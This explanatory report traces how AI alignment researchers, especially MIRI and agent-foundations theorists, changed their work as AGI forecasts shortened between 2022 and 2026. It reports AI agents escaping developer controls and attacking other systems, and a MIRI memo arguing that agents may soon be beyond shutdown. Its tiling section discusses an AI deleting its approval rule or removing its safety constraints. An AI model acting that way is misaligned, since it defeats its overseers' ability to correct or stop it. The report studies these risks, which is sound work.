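# How alignment researchers changed their work as AI forecasts shortened, 2022 to 2026

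## How forecasts shortened after 2022, and what alignment researchers were working on

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. In 2022 a few hundred people worked on it at nonprofit institutes, universities and AI companies. Much of their work concerned systems that did not yet exist, especially artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Researchers choosing a project therefore have to guess how soon AGI will arrive. A fifteen-year programme is a poor choice if AGI is five years away, unless someone else or an AI system can finish it.

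OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. Reasoning models work through a long chain of thought before they answer. After each release, many alignment researchers shortened their timelines, which are their forecasts of when AGI or some other specified level of AI will arrive. Some then moved from theory to policy, gave up long research programmes for quicker ones, or left research altogether. Others with equally short timelines continued the same work.

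### The main kinds of work around 2022

Nobody published an agreed schedule for any of this research, so the periods given for each kind are rough.

Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what agents are and how they reason, decide and modify themselves. The best-known organization doing this work was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California. Textbook decision theory places the agent outside the world it reasons about, but a real AI system is part of its world, cannot hold a complete model of it, and may be able to rewrite its own code. A typical problem was to define what it would mean for such a system to reason well. Theorists hoped that an answer would let engineers design a safe system on purpose, because otherwise they could only test an opaque one and hope it was safe. The work had no set completion date, and plans that relied on it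 needed decades rather than years.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations. By 2022 they had traced some small mechanisms, such as the part of a language model that detects a repeated sequence and continues it. They hoped eventually to reverse-engineer whole models, so that an overseer could inspect one to see whether it was deceiving its users. One obstacle was that a single neuron often helps represent many unrelated things. Most practitioners thought the field was young and would need years, perhaps a decade, before anyone could rely on it for safety.

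Evaluations test what an AI system can do or tends to do, and developers and others use them to judge its risk. Few researchers specialized in them in 2022. The team that later became METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, began its work that year and tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. An evaluation can be useful within months because it concerns a model that is about to be released, but it goes out of date almost as quickly.

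Governance research covers law, standards, international agreements and control over the chips that train large models. Researchers on its technical side study questions such as how one country could verify another's limits on computing power. The pace of governance work depends on legislatures. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Someone who began work on a comparable measure in 2022 could expect to wait at least three years for a result, and longer for a treaty.

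### The forecasts and their definitions

The longest comparable series comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish in machine learning. It asks about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, reported a 50 percent chance of this by 2059, only two years earlier than the 2061 given in the 2016 survey. The group collected the 2022 answers between June and August, before ChatGPT's release, from authors at two large conferences (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers from six publication venues, the date was 2047, twelve years earlier than the previous survey's. The survey published in September 2026 put it at 2042.

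The wording of a survey question can affect the forecast more than the year it is asked. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents put machines that can do every task about 23 years away, but when asked about the automation of every occupation, they put it 92 years away.

Forecasts on Metaculus, an online platform that combines its users' predictions, are much earlier, partly because its definitions are narrower. Its question on "weakly general AI" requires a single system that passes a fairly easy Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a human), resolves ambiguous pronouns, does well on school mathematics and learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Its question on "general AI" has harder criteria. In a copy of that question on the prediction market Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, the first criterion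 is a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can also send images and audio. Another criterion involves assembling a complicated model car, so a system could automate most office work and still not qualify.

| Date of reading | Median for "weakly general AI" | Median for "general AI" |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 24 March 2023 | a little over two years away | about ten years away |
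| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| late October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The first row comes from Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* and the second from Chris_Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023). The other rows are readings from Metaculus's own pages, including *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) for the August 2025 forecast of 2032 and a Metaculus page for the June 2026 forecast.

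In the five months between the first two rows, which included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the predicted date for general AI moved about seven years closer. Readers who plotted the data under Chris_Leong's post found that the steepest fall had begun before ChatGPT, around the turn of 2022, when a run of large models and new prompting methods appeared. One reader fitted a straight line to the whole series, found that the predicted date was falling by 5.5 years per calendar year, and extrapolated to AGI in October 2025. The forecasting question was still open after that month.

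The median forecasts then moved later. In August 2025, the median forecast put "weakly general AI" about 20 months away. By July 2026 it was 25 months away, so the forecast date had slipped by about 16 months. By late October 2026, the median was down to about ten months. The distributions were wide throughout. In the October forecast for general AI, the middle half ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

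Other groups expect AGI much later. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament with 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) and 89 experts. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI", defined by criteria that lie between the two Metaculus definitions, was 2060. The AI specialists said 2046, but only nine of them answered. Yet when the organisers later asked the superforecasters about AI cheap enough to substitute fully for human labour, they gave it a 13 percent chance by 2070.

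The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median AGI date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel considered 80 percent likely, and define AGI as AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The 2050 date and the 2046 date from 2022 answer different questions, so the later date does not show that experts had grown more sceptical. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, found that all five kinds of expert it looked at had shortened their estimates in recent years, and that none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable.

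Group medians can also move because different people answer. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* avoids this by following individuals who made at least two dated forecasts. Even people who studied the subject closely disagreed by a factor of ten. In the 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years until AI could automate 99 percent of fully remote jobs. Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy said 13 years, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch said 40. By early 2025, Cotra's figure had fallen to 6 to 8 years.

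### Time horizons

From 2025 many of these forecasters relied on one measurement, METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains the method. METR pools tasks that range from a few seconds of work to about eight hours, times human experts on them, and uses those times to measure difficulty. It then runs each model on the tasks and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*), where *k* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon.

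METR's figure is 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026. That is about eight doublings in three years. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its suite has too few tasks that long.

A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half of its attempts at tasks of that length, and the tasks come mostly from software, so the horizon doesn't show that the model can do every two-day job. The horizon also depends heavily on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon for that model of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent and 27 minutes at 80 percent. Second Thoughts argued in 2025 that METR's study offered little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive dates.

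Still, the measure kept surprising people who knew it well. In January 2026, Cotra, who had by then joined METR, published forecasts for the year. About a month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she called her software engineering forecasts much too conservative. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published that spring, raised the estimated probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to just under 30. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, lengthened its forecasts in late 2025 and then shortened them again.

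In November 2026 METR published the findings of an 11-week investigation of Anthropic's internal research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that the report "updated many towards shorter timelines", though he had expected much the same result.

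### The calls to re-plan

In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, and reported an unexpected score of 25 percent on a set of very hard mathematics problems. Within weeks, people in the field were telling one another to reconsider their plans.

Early in 2025, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that many AI safety researchers read, listed seven developments as reasons for readers to re-evaluate their work. One was shorter timelines. The others were the second Trump presidency, o1's method of improving answers by using more computing time, the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap imitation of that method, spending on data centres, the prospect of companies keeping their best models for internal use, and the near absence of extinction risk from mainstream discussion of AI. Anyone who changed their work that winter could have been responding to several of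 these developments at once.

The post recommended heavily discounting plans that take several years, and favoured public communication, work inside the leading AI companies and contact with the new administration. It argued that even a 30 percent chance of AGI within four years could justify making that scenario the top priority, because the short scenarios come first and preparing for them often does little harm if AGI takes longer. This argument holds for someone choosing between two quick projects, but it is much weaker for a theorist in the middle of a ten-year programme, who would give up the scenarios in which the programme could succeed. A commenter disputed the advice to work inside AI companies, arguing that open models had come closer to the frontier and that researchers inside the labs mostly seemed worse placed to do research than those outside.

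*Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2024) gave more detailed advice on what researchers should do. Nikola Jurkovic had led small workshops on the question for around 50 people in total. His median forecast for AGI was the end of 2027, and he defined AGI as a system able to perform 95 percent of the remote labour that existed in 2022. He expected humans to do most of the research through 2026 and AI agents to do most of it afterwards. He therefore thought human researchers should mainly work out how to delegate research to those agents safely and how to tell whether the safeguards on them were adequate. In his view, the only work that mattered was work that had to be finished before AGI, since AGI could "do the rest". He told researchers outside the companies to multiply a project's importance by the probability that a company would use it. He accepted that some projects would be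 useful only if AGI took much longer to arrive, and he would give those less weight.

In February 2026 Jurkovic moved his median forecast to the end of 2029, saying that AI progress had affected the real world less than he had expected, but that his recommendations still stood. In November 2026 he moved it back to around the end of 2027, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. In a later post, he urges most people in AI safety without a technical role to choose work that could produce a pause or a marked slowdown within 6 to 12 months. He kept his 2024 advice through a two-year change in his forecast, which suggests that the advice depended more on AGI being near than on any particular year.

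Short forecasts also led researchers to different conclusions about what to work on. One of the posts that link to Jurkovic's, from January 2025, advises researchers in its title to delay engineering-heavy projects, because AI would soon automate that work.

### What counts as a case

A case counts here only if a person or team already in alignment research made a lasting change in what they work on and publicly explained why, since advice to re-plan does not show that anyone did. This leaves out newcomers who chose a field with short timelines already in mind, researchers who revised a forecast but kept their project, and people whose motives others have inferred from a change of employer. The criterion also favours people who like to explain themselves in public, and they do so after the decision, when a forecast may look like a tidier reason than a stalled project or a lost grant. Theorists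 who expected AGI soon and kept working on theory do not meet the criterion, but they are the best available check on it because they had the same reason to change their work.

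## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute turns from research to policy and public communication

For most of its first two decades, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did technical research on how people could build AI more capable than themselves without causing a catastrophe. Since 2023 it has mainly tried to persuade governments to stop anyone from building such AI. In June 2024 it parted with the team behind its best-known theoretical work. MIRI's leaders explained each step publicly, so the change is well documented. But it is hard to attribute the change to shorter forecasts, because the leaders had already expected AGI soon for some years.

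### Strategy up to 2022

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. They wanted to hasten the arrival of smarter-than-human AI because they assumed that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to believe that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to what researchers now call the alignment problem. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people who cared about extinction risk and about reasoning well. Most of this history comes from *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, a January 2024 post in which Malo Bourgon, who had become chief executive the previous October, announced and defended the turn to policy.

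MIRI made agent foundations its focus in 2013. As part of that change it put less effort into public outreach, according to the online *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, so its turn to public communication in 2023 partly reversed the earlier choice. In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to a new set of alignment projects that required much more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led the organization, wrote that this push had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work, and that they were looking for another plan.

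They didn't find one in the next two years. MIRI gave smaller-scale support to agent foundations and the 2017 projects, tried other research ideas, held long written discussions with other researchers, and helped set up a shared office for organizations such as Redwood Research. The Agent Foundations team stayed the same size, as MIRI did not try to enlarge it. MIRI's leaders also wrote up their very bleak view of the situation. In late 2021 Yudkowsky called the position "incredibly grim" and wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone. On 1 April 2022 he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The post was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that it opened by declaring it obvious that humanity would not solve the alignment problem.

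MIRI began to cut back its alignment research about two years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Its spending peaked in 2020 and reached its lowest point in 2022. The forecasts that shortened after ChatGPT's release therefore cannot explain the cutback, although they may help explain what MIRI did next.

### The reasons given for the change

In his post, Bourgon listed policy, communications and research as MIRI's objectives, and said research would probably rank below the other two. The policy aim was for the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better and could keep it from malicious or careless actors. If governments would not go that far, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical capability to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided to. The communications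 work was meant to support the policy work.

MIRI changed course partly because it had lost hope of a technical solution in time. Bourgon wrote that researchers understood vastly less about aligning smarter-than-human systems than the task would probably require, that nobody, including MIRI, had made much progress, and that most of the field worked on questions that were peripheral to the main difficulties or assumed them away. This judgement is mainly about the pace of research, and it would count against a research programme even if AGI were twenty years away. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported that MIRI had become more pessimistic about humanity solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop.

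Another reason was that OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and GPT-4 were more impressive than some people at MIRI had expected. Bourgon added, however, that "we already had short timelines". For some staff, the models made it seem more plausible that developers could reach a world-destroying AGI with few or no further algorithmic advances. This changed their view of how AGI might be built as much as when, though a route that needs no new discoveries is likely to be shorter.

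The public reaction to AI risk also surprised MIRI. In March 2023 *TIME* published an article in which Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, enforced by international agreement. It was the most visited page on the magazine's site for a week. That spring Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in machine learning, spoke publicly about the danger. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In December Bourgon took part in a US Senate forum on AI, which the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests for their probability of a doomsday scenario. Bourgon wrote that nobody at MIRI would have predicted this at the start of the year. *Written statement* (Bourgon, 2023) still introduced MIRI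 to the senators as a nonprofit that studied technical challenges, weeks before he announced that research would be a lower priority than policy.

These reasons depended on forecasts to different degrees. If alignment needs several decades of work, as MIRI's leaders seem to have believed, then shortening the forecast for AGI from fifteen years to nine makes little difference, because the research programme fails either way. In 2021 they already had short timelines and little hope for research, but they did not turn to policy because an enforceable international agreement seemed even less likely than a technical breakthrough. Bourgon wrote that the obvious difficulties of such an agreement had kept MIRI's hopes on technical work "until recently". The main change in 2023 was that officials and the public were willing to listen. The decision still depended on short timelines, since without them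 MIRI could have waited for research to improve, but MIRI had held those timelines for some time.

Bourgon thought the new policy plan was also very unlikely to succeed. He chose it because every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to work.

### How soon MIRI expected AGI

In a footnote, Bourgon reported an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, which used the definition of AGI from a Metaculus question. The median answer put AGI nine years away, or about 2032, and the mean was 14.6 years. A majority answered less than ten years, but one researcher answered 52. In a small group, that one answer may account for much of the gap between median and mean. If ten people had replied, for example, the mean without it would be about 10.4 years.

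MIRI's median forecast of nine years was close to that of the forecasters on Metaculus, who in March 2023 put general AI about ten years away. But MIRI's leaders were more pessimistic than most people in the field about what alignment research could achieve in nine years.

One commenter on LessWrong, the online forum where much alignment discussion takes place, disputed that estimate but not the forecast. The commenter argued that alignment might well be solvable within ten years, because perhaps only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach, and many of them shared the same background assumptions. Physicists in the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether because they assumed absolute rest existed, and their lack of progress was a poor guide to how soon special relativity would arrive. The commenter wanted more people working from independent starting points,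 and worried that the growing enthusiasm for policy would discourage them.

This objection is fair against anyone who treats past failure as proof that the problem is intractable. It is less useful to an organization deciding how to use a particular nine years, since the history of physics gives no reason to expect the breakthrough within them. Someone replying from MIRI's side was comfortable relying on the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time, and said that without that premise they would be much less keen on government intervention. Another commenter warned that if alignment seemed to make progress over the next few years, whether or not the progress was real, MIRI would lose the credibility that its new strategy depended on.

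MIRI later stated its expectations more loosely. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024, revised December 2025), a long statement of its position, says that its staff would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. That range is compatible with the 2023 poll. It is also wide enough that the case for a halt does not depend on a particular year, so MIRI would have little reason to return to research if forecasts slipped by two or three years.

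### The dissenting footnote

In a footnote to the January 2024 post, a senior staff member identified as Lisa also recorded a dissent. The acknowledgements name Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research programme. She agreed that MIRI could contribute to communications and policy in the short term, but she thought research was its greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term. She thought MIRI should keep a substantial focus on research and hire more empirical researchers.

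Thiergart wanted to redirect research towards regulation, for example by working out how regulators could use metrics to set safety standards, which she considered a priority for at least the next one or two years. Theorists could use their experience in agent foundations to build frameworks for this. She thought there was a shortage of technical arguments, preferably based on experiments, that would convince scientific advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies, and that MIRI, as an outside organization, might be unusually able to supply them. She expected more from influencing the companies and building a consensus among researchers than from substantial regulation within one to three years.

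Bourgon published the dissent without answering it, but his own reasoning implies a reply. Comparative advantage helps an organization choose among useful activities, but it isn't a reason to start work that will finish too late. Bourgon doubted that alignment research would succeed in time unless policy gave it more time. Thiergart expected research to produce results in the medium to long term, which MIRI's leaders feared would never come.

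The reply is a strong argument against long-range alignment theory, but much of what Thiergart proposed could have produced results within two years. On this shorter-term work, the two sides disagreed about whom MIRI should address and how likely governments were to act. MIRI moved partway towards her view when it set up a Technical Governance Team, which does research for officials and other policy researchers. Her doubts about the pace of regulation have so far proved correct with regard to a halt. At a public forum in April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, who shares MIRI's worry, said there had been "no serious discussion" of the existential threat in the Senate.

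### The end of the Agent Foundations team

In its June 2024 newsletter, five months after Bourgon's post, MIRI announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Of its decisions, MIRI linked this one most directly to timelines. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but as AI capabilities advanced, they had become increasingly pessimistic about this kind of work "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes" and had moved on to other priorities.

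No other statement by MIRI links forecasts so plainly to the closing of a research programme. The statement combines an estimate of how soon AGI will come with an estimate of how long the theory needs, and either could have changed more. It gives rapid progress in AI as the reason for the change of mind, which suggests that the AGI estimate changed more. But MIRI's history suggests that the time needed for the theory also mattered, because MIRI had moved its main effort away from agent foundations in 2017 and had not tried to expand the team in 2021 and 2022, when timelines were longer than in 2024.

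Before deciding, the leadership considered keeping the team by giving it a different focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship. In fiscal sponsorship, an established nonprofit receives and administers donations for a project that has no legal status of its own. The group's funding would have been restricted to its own work. MIRI had a similar arrangement with the survey group AI Impacts. The leadership rejected both options and concluded that parting ways "made the most sense", without giving detailed reasons. It praised the team's work and thanked its members.

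Sponsorship would presumably have required little of MIRI, so a lack of time does not fully explain the decision not to offer it. A halt is meant to gain time that theorists working on the foundations of alignment could use, so an organization campaigning for one might be expected to keep such a group going. Part of the reason may be in another footnote to the January post. Soares and Yudkowsky both believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They wanted people to pursue cognitive enhancement first, for example by uploading human minds to computers, and to leave alignment to the smarter humans who resulted. Anyone who holds this view will see limited value in present-day theory even if a halt succeeds. The team may also have had its own reason to separate, since some funders of mathematical research would not want to support a campaign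 to stop AI development.

MIRI continued to support a small amount of alignment research. In 2026 one of its researchers, Max Harms, was still working on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets its operators correct it or shut it down.

### Governance research and the draft agreement

MIRI spent much of 2024 hiring and training people for the new work. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, published that May, communications manager Gretta Duleba wrote that MIRI's main audience was policymakers. She said MIRI wanted to "shatter" the Overton window, rather than shift it. The Overton window is the range of ideas that mainstream politics treats as acceptable.

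The Technical Governance Team began by responding to official consultations. It commented on documents related to the AI risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, and on a proposal by four senators. In 2024 and 2025 it took part in the working groups on the EU's code of practice for AI developers. In spring 2025 it published a research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*.

A central problem for the team is how to verify an agreement to stop training large models. A government will probably refuse to sign if it cannot find out whether its rivals are complying. The team's report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers how states could track the location of AI chips, check that nobody is using them for large-scale training, and evaluate what existing models can do. MIRI (2026) issued a plain-language summary in March.

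In September 2025 MIRI published an annotated draft treaty alongside Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The team expanded it into *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI (2026) dates to November 2025. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human abilities. The expanded draft runs to 55 pages, according to the newsletter Against Moloch (*AI Radar #27*), and is meant to show that a global halt is feasible. In another paper, the team compared four ways the world might govern AI that is about to surpass humans, and concluded that only a halt avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. In June 2026 MIRI reported six more papers, all for a workshop on technical governance at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul.

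Members of the team also advise officials in person. Late in 2025, the researcher Aaron Scher spoke about verification to the scientific advisory board of the UN Secretary-General, and Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. That December, MIRI (2025) reported that people in government and at think tanks found the team's papers useful, and that some called them among the best of their kind. MIRI has an interest in reporting such praise, and it did not name the people who gave it. It also acknowledged that the team had so far dealt mostly with high-level questions, such as whether computing power can be monitored at all, and was only beginning to write specific measures that a legislator could introduce.

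The team is the part of MIRI most like its former self, since it still publishes technical papers on unsolved problems, though these now concern chips and inspections instead of rational agency. A verification scheme can be useful within a few years if governments want one, but engineers can't rely on a theory of agency until it is complete or nearly complete.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

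The largest communications project was a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on 16 September 2025. It argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's, everyone on Earth will die, and that governments can still prevent this.

The book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* list for combined print and electronic nonfiction and eighth among hardcovers, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. MIRI said it would earn no net income from the book because producing and promoting it had cost far more than it brought in. *The New Yorker*, *The Guardian* and Audible included it in their lists of the year's best books. Its endorsers included Bengio, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the actress Whoopi Goldberg and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

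MIRI said reviews of the book were often polarized, with some journalists calling it essential and others dismissing it. Kraus, reviewing it for the legal and security publication *Lawfare*, found that its case depended on three unsettled questions. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained that it offered almost no empirical evidence. They run Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they were also defending themselves. Erdil had much longer timelines than MIRI, and in 2023 he estimated that the automation of nearly all remote work was 40 years away. The book's defenders answered that an argument about systems that do not yet exist has to rely partly on reasoning from premises. That is true, but readers who doubt a premise still have little evidence to judge it by.

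Others disputed Yudkowsky and Soares's account of machine motivation. The two treat whether a chess program "wants" to win as a matter of definition. *Consciousness Still Matters*, an essay in The Hinternet, replies that much of their argument makes sense only if AI systems come to have intentions of their own. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists further critiques by the philosophers Joe Carlsmith and Will MacAskill.

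There is less evidence that the book had a political effect than that it attracted publicity. Several members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking. Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy at a hearing in January 2026, and cited it in February when he announced that he was pushing legislation to keep AI controllable. Yudkowsky and Soares, with other researchers, briefed Sanders, who released a video of the meeting. These events show that Yudkowsky and Soares had access to politicians, which MIRI lacked in 2022. In December 2025, more than two years into its new strategy, MIRI wrote that it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence, and that it needed to hire someone to measure which arguments and formats worked. A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked for concrete reasons why a donor who cared about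 effectiveness should choose MIRI over other organizations. A staff member replied in a personal capacity.

### Money

In December 2024, MIRI had just over two years of reserves, more than it had usually had at the time of its past fundraisers (MIRI, 2024), so its change of strategy was not a way to present cuts forced by a shortage of funds. The new strategy also put its income at risk, because its leaders did not know how many of the donors who had funded alignment research would fund a public campaign.

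The institute spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023. Its spending stayed within that range after it turned to policy, until the 2026 budget.

| Year | Spending |
|---|---|
| 2020 | $7.7 million, the highest of 2019 to 2024 |
| 2022 | $5.4 million, the lowest of 2019 to 2024 |
| 2024 | $5.6 million, projected near the end of the year |
| 2025 | about $7.1 million, projected in December |
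| 2026 | $8 million in the median budget, over $10 million at the upper end |

MIRI's 2026 budget assigned about $3.2 million to outreach, $2.6 million to operations and $2.3 million to research. MIRI counts most of its governance work as research, so that category no longer consists mainly of alignment work.

In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years. It expected to end the year with $10 million and wanted $16 million, enough for two years, so it set a target of $6 million. It raised $3.4 million. About $1.8 million came from individual donors, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker that supports work on extinction risk, matched the first $1.6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) estimates that there were about 350 donors, 195 of them new. The 155 returning donors supplied 62 percent of the money, so the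 new donors gave less on average. Many of MIRI's earlier supporters had evidently accepted its turn to policy and public communication.

In January 2026 an anonymous donor gave MIRI $2.9 million to complete its fundraising target, and soon afterwards Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. The fundraiser and these two gifts together roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. By March the communications team had grown from 5 people to 13.

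### MIRI in 2026

In June 2026 MIRI announced AI StopWatch, a service that publishes daily news and commentary on AI. It covers jobs, privacy and robots as well as extinction risk, because MIRI hopes that readers who come for the other subjects will be more open to its views on extinction. In an op-ed in *The Hill* in spring 2026, MIRI called on the US government to lead in coordinating a global halt.

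Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026) published a retrospective on the first anniversary of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, using the same main title. It reviewed a year in which AI agents had escaped their developers' controls and attacked other companies' systems. By early November, MIRI had also published "Meeting the moment", which responded to those incidents, to a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, and to calls for a possible slowdown from heads of AI companies and over a thousand employees. In the same period, Scher published a position paper that Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on MIRI's behalf.

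By 3 December MIRI had added a memo on self-sufficient agents. In it, MIRI rejects the common suggestion that a company or government could simply shut down a rogue system, arguing that agents will probably soon be able to operate outside human control. If so, the off switch MIRI proposed in January 2024 would also have to be ready before agents gain that ability.

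## Theorists who kept to theory

MIRI parted ways with its Agent Foundations team at the end of June 2024 because its leaders no longer expected such work to succeed in time. Two of the team's best-known members, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, continued the research. They had co-written *Embedded Agency*, about agents that are part of the world they reason about. A reader of MIRI's announcement asked how the two would support themselves. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work together outside MIRI, also continued with theory, even though Wentworth thought in late 2024 that self-improving AI might be two or three years away.

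### Demski after MIRI

By early August 2024 Demski had been unemployed for just over a month and had no funding. He had spent much of his research time that year on the discussions that ended with the team's closure, and later on grant applications and a job search. He opened an account on Patreon, where supporters pay monthly, though he didn't expect it to become his main income. Readers told him he was asking for too little, and one proposed a tier of $10,000 a month, enough for a full research salary.

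He expected to continue with agent foundations, and several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to keep doing roughly what he had been doing. People at MIRI could consistently give this advice just as MIRI closed the team, because an organization can doubt that a field will produce results in time and still think that a specialist in it would achieve less in any other field.

Demski now planned to work more openly, publishing more and holding some of his research calls in public. MIRI had kept some of its research secret, on the idea that a good enough result would lead to something, although he never knew quite what. He thought the secrecy had slowed the research by cutting off feedback, and it had left him somewhat burned out.

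### Tiling

Demski's main research problem is tiling, the question of when an agent that can rewrite itself or build a successor will preserve a given property. Suppose a company tells an AI system to cut costs but to ask a manager before signing any contract above $10,000. If the system can edit its own code and the approval rule only hinders cost-cutting, it has a reason to delete the rule. A set of properties tiles if agents that have them, and whose successors also have them, will never choose a modification that removes them.

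Demski (2024), in *Seeking Collaborators*, argued that tiling matters even for a system that nobody intends to let modify itself. If a system would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its operators are in effect fighting it and have to make sure it never gets that chance. He also saw tiling as a general theory of trust. An agent deciding whether to hand over to a more intelligent successor can't predict the successor's actions in detail, so it has to base its trust on something more general, such as an understanding of the successor's goals. People deciding whether to rely on an AI system are in much the same position.

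The forum post *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with a toy program. In a simplified version, people can ask the program, X, to do something forbidden or to accept another program, Y, as its successor. A program is safe if it refuses the forbidden thing and accepts only safe successors. X refuses the forbidden thing and accepts Y only if it can prove that Y is safe, so X is safe as long as its proofs are sound.

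If X is offered an exact copy of itself, it must prove that X is safe before it can accept. To do that, it must prove, for every program Y, that if X can prove Y safe, then Y is safe. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, implies that X can prove a statement of the form "if X can prove S, then S" only if it can also prove S. So if X could prove the statement about every Y, it could prove every program safe, including the dangerous ones. A sound X therefore never finds the proof it needs, and it rejects its copy even though the copy is safe. In the post, a small change to the setup restores X's trust in itself.

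Demski has lost interest in the version of tiling based on logical proof. He prefers results about probabilities, in which an agent judges a modification by how well it expects things to go. The difficulty is that such an agent needs some way to have beliefs about itself. MIRI researchers first provided one with reflective oracles, imaginary devices that give a computation advance access to the output of any computation, including its own. But an agent can easily trust a successor if it can foresee everything the successor will do, so results that rely on such oracles do not address the realistic case. Logical induction, mainly Garrabrant's work, comes closer by describing how a reasoner can hold sensible probabilities about calculations it has not finished.

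One limited tiling result exists for agents based on logical induction, and Demski thought the clearest open problems lay there. He could imagine theorists solving all of them without learning much about whether people can trust AI, because the results assume an agent whose values are completely specified. His longer-term aim is a tiling result that holds when the people an AI serves are unsure what they want. Nobody knows how long that will take, so it is very hard to plan tiling research around a forecast.

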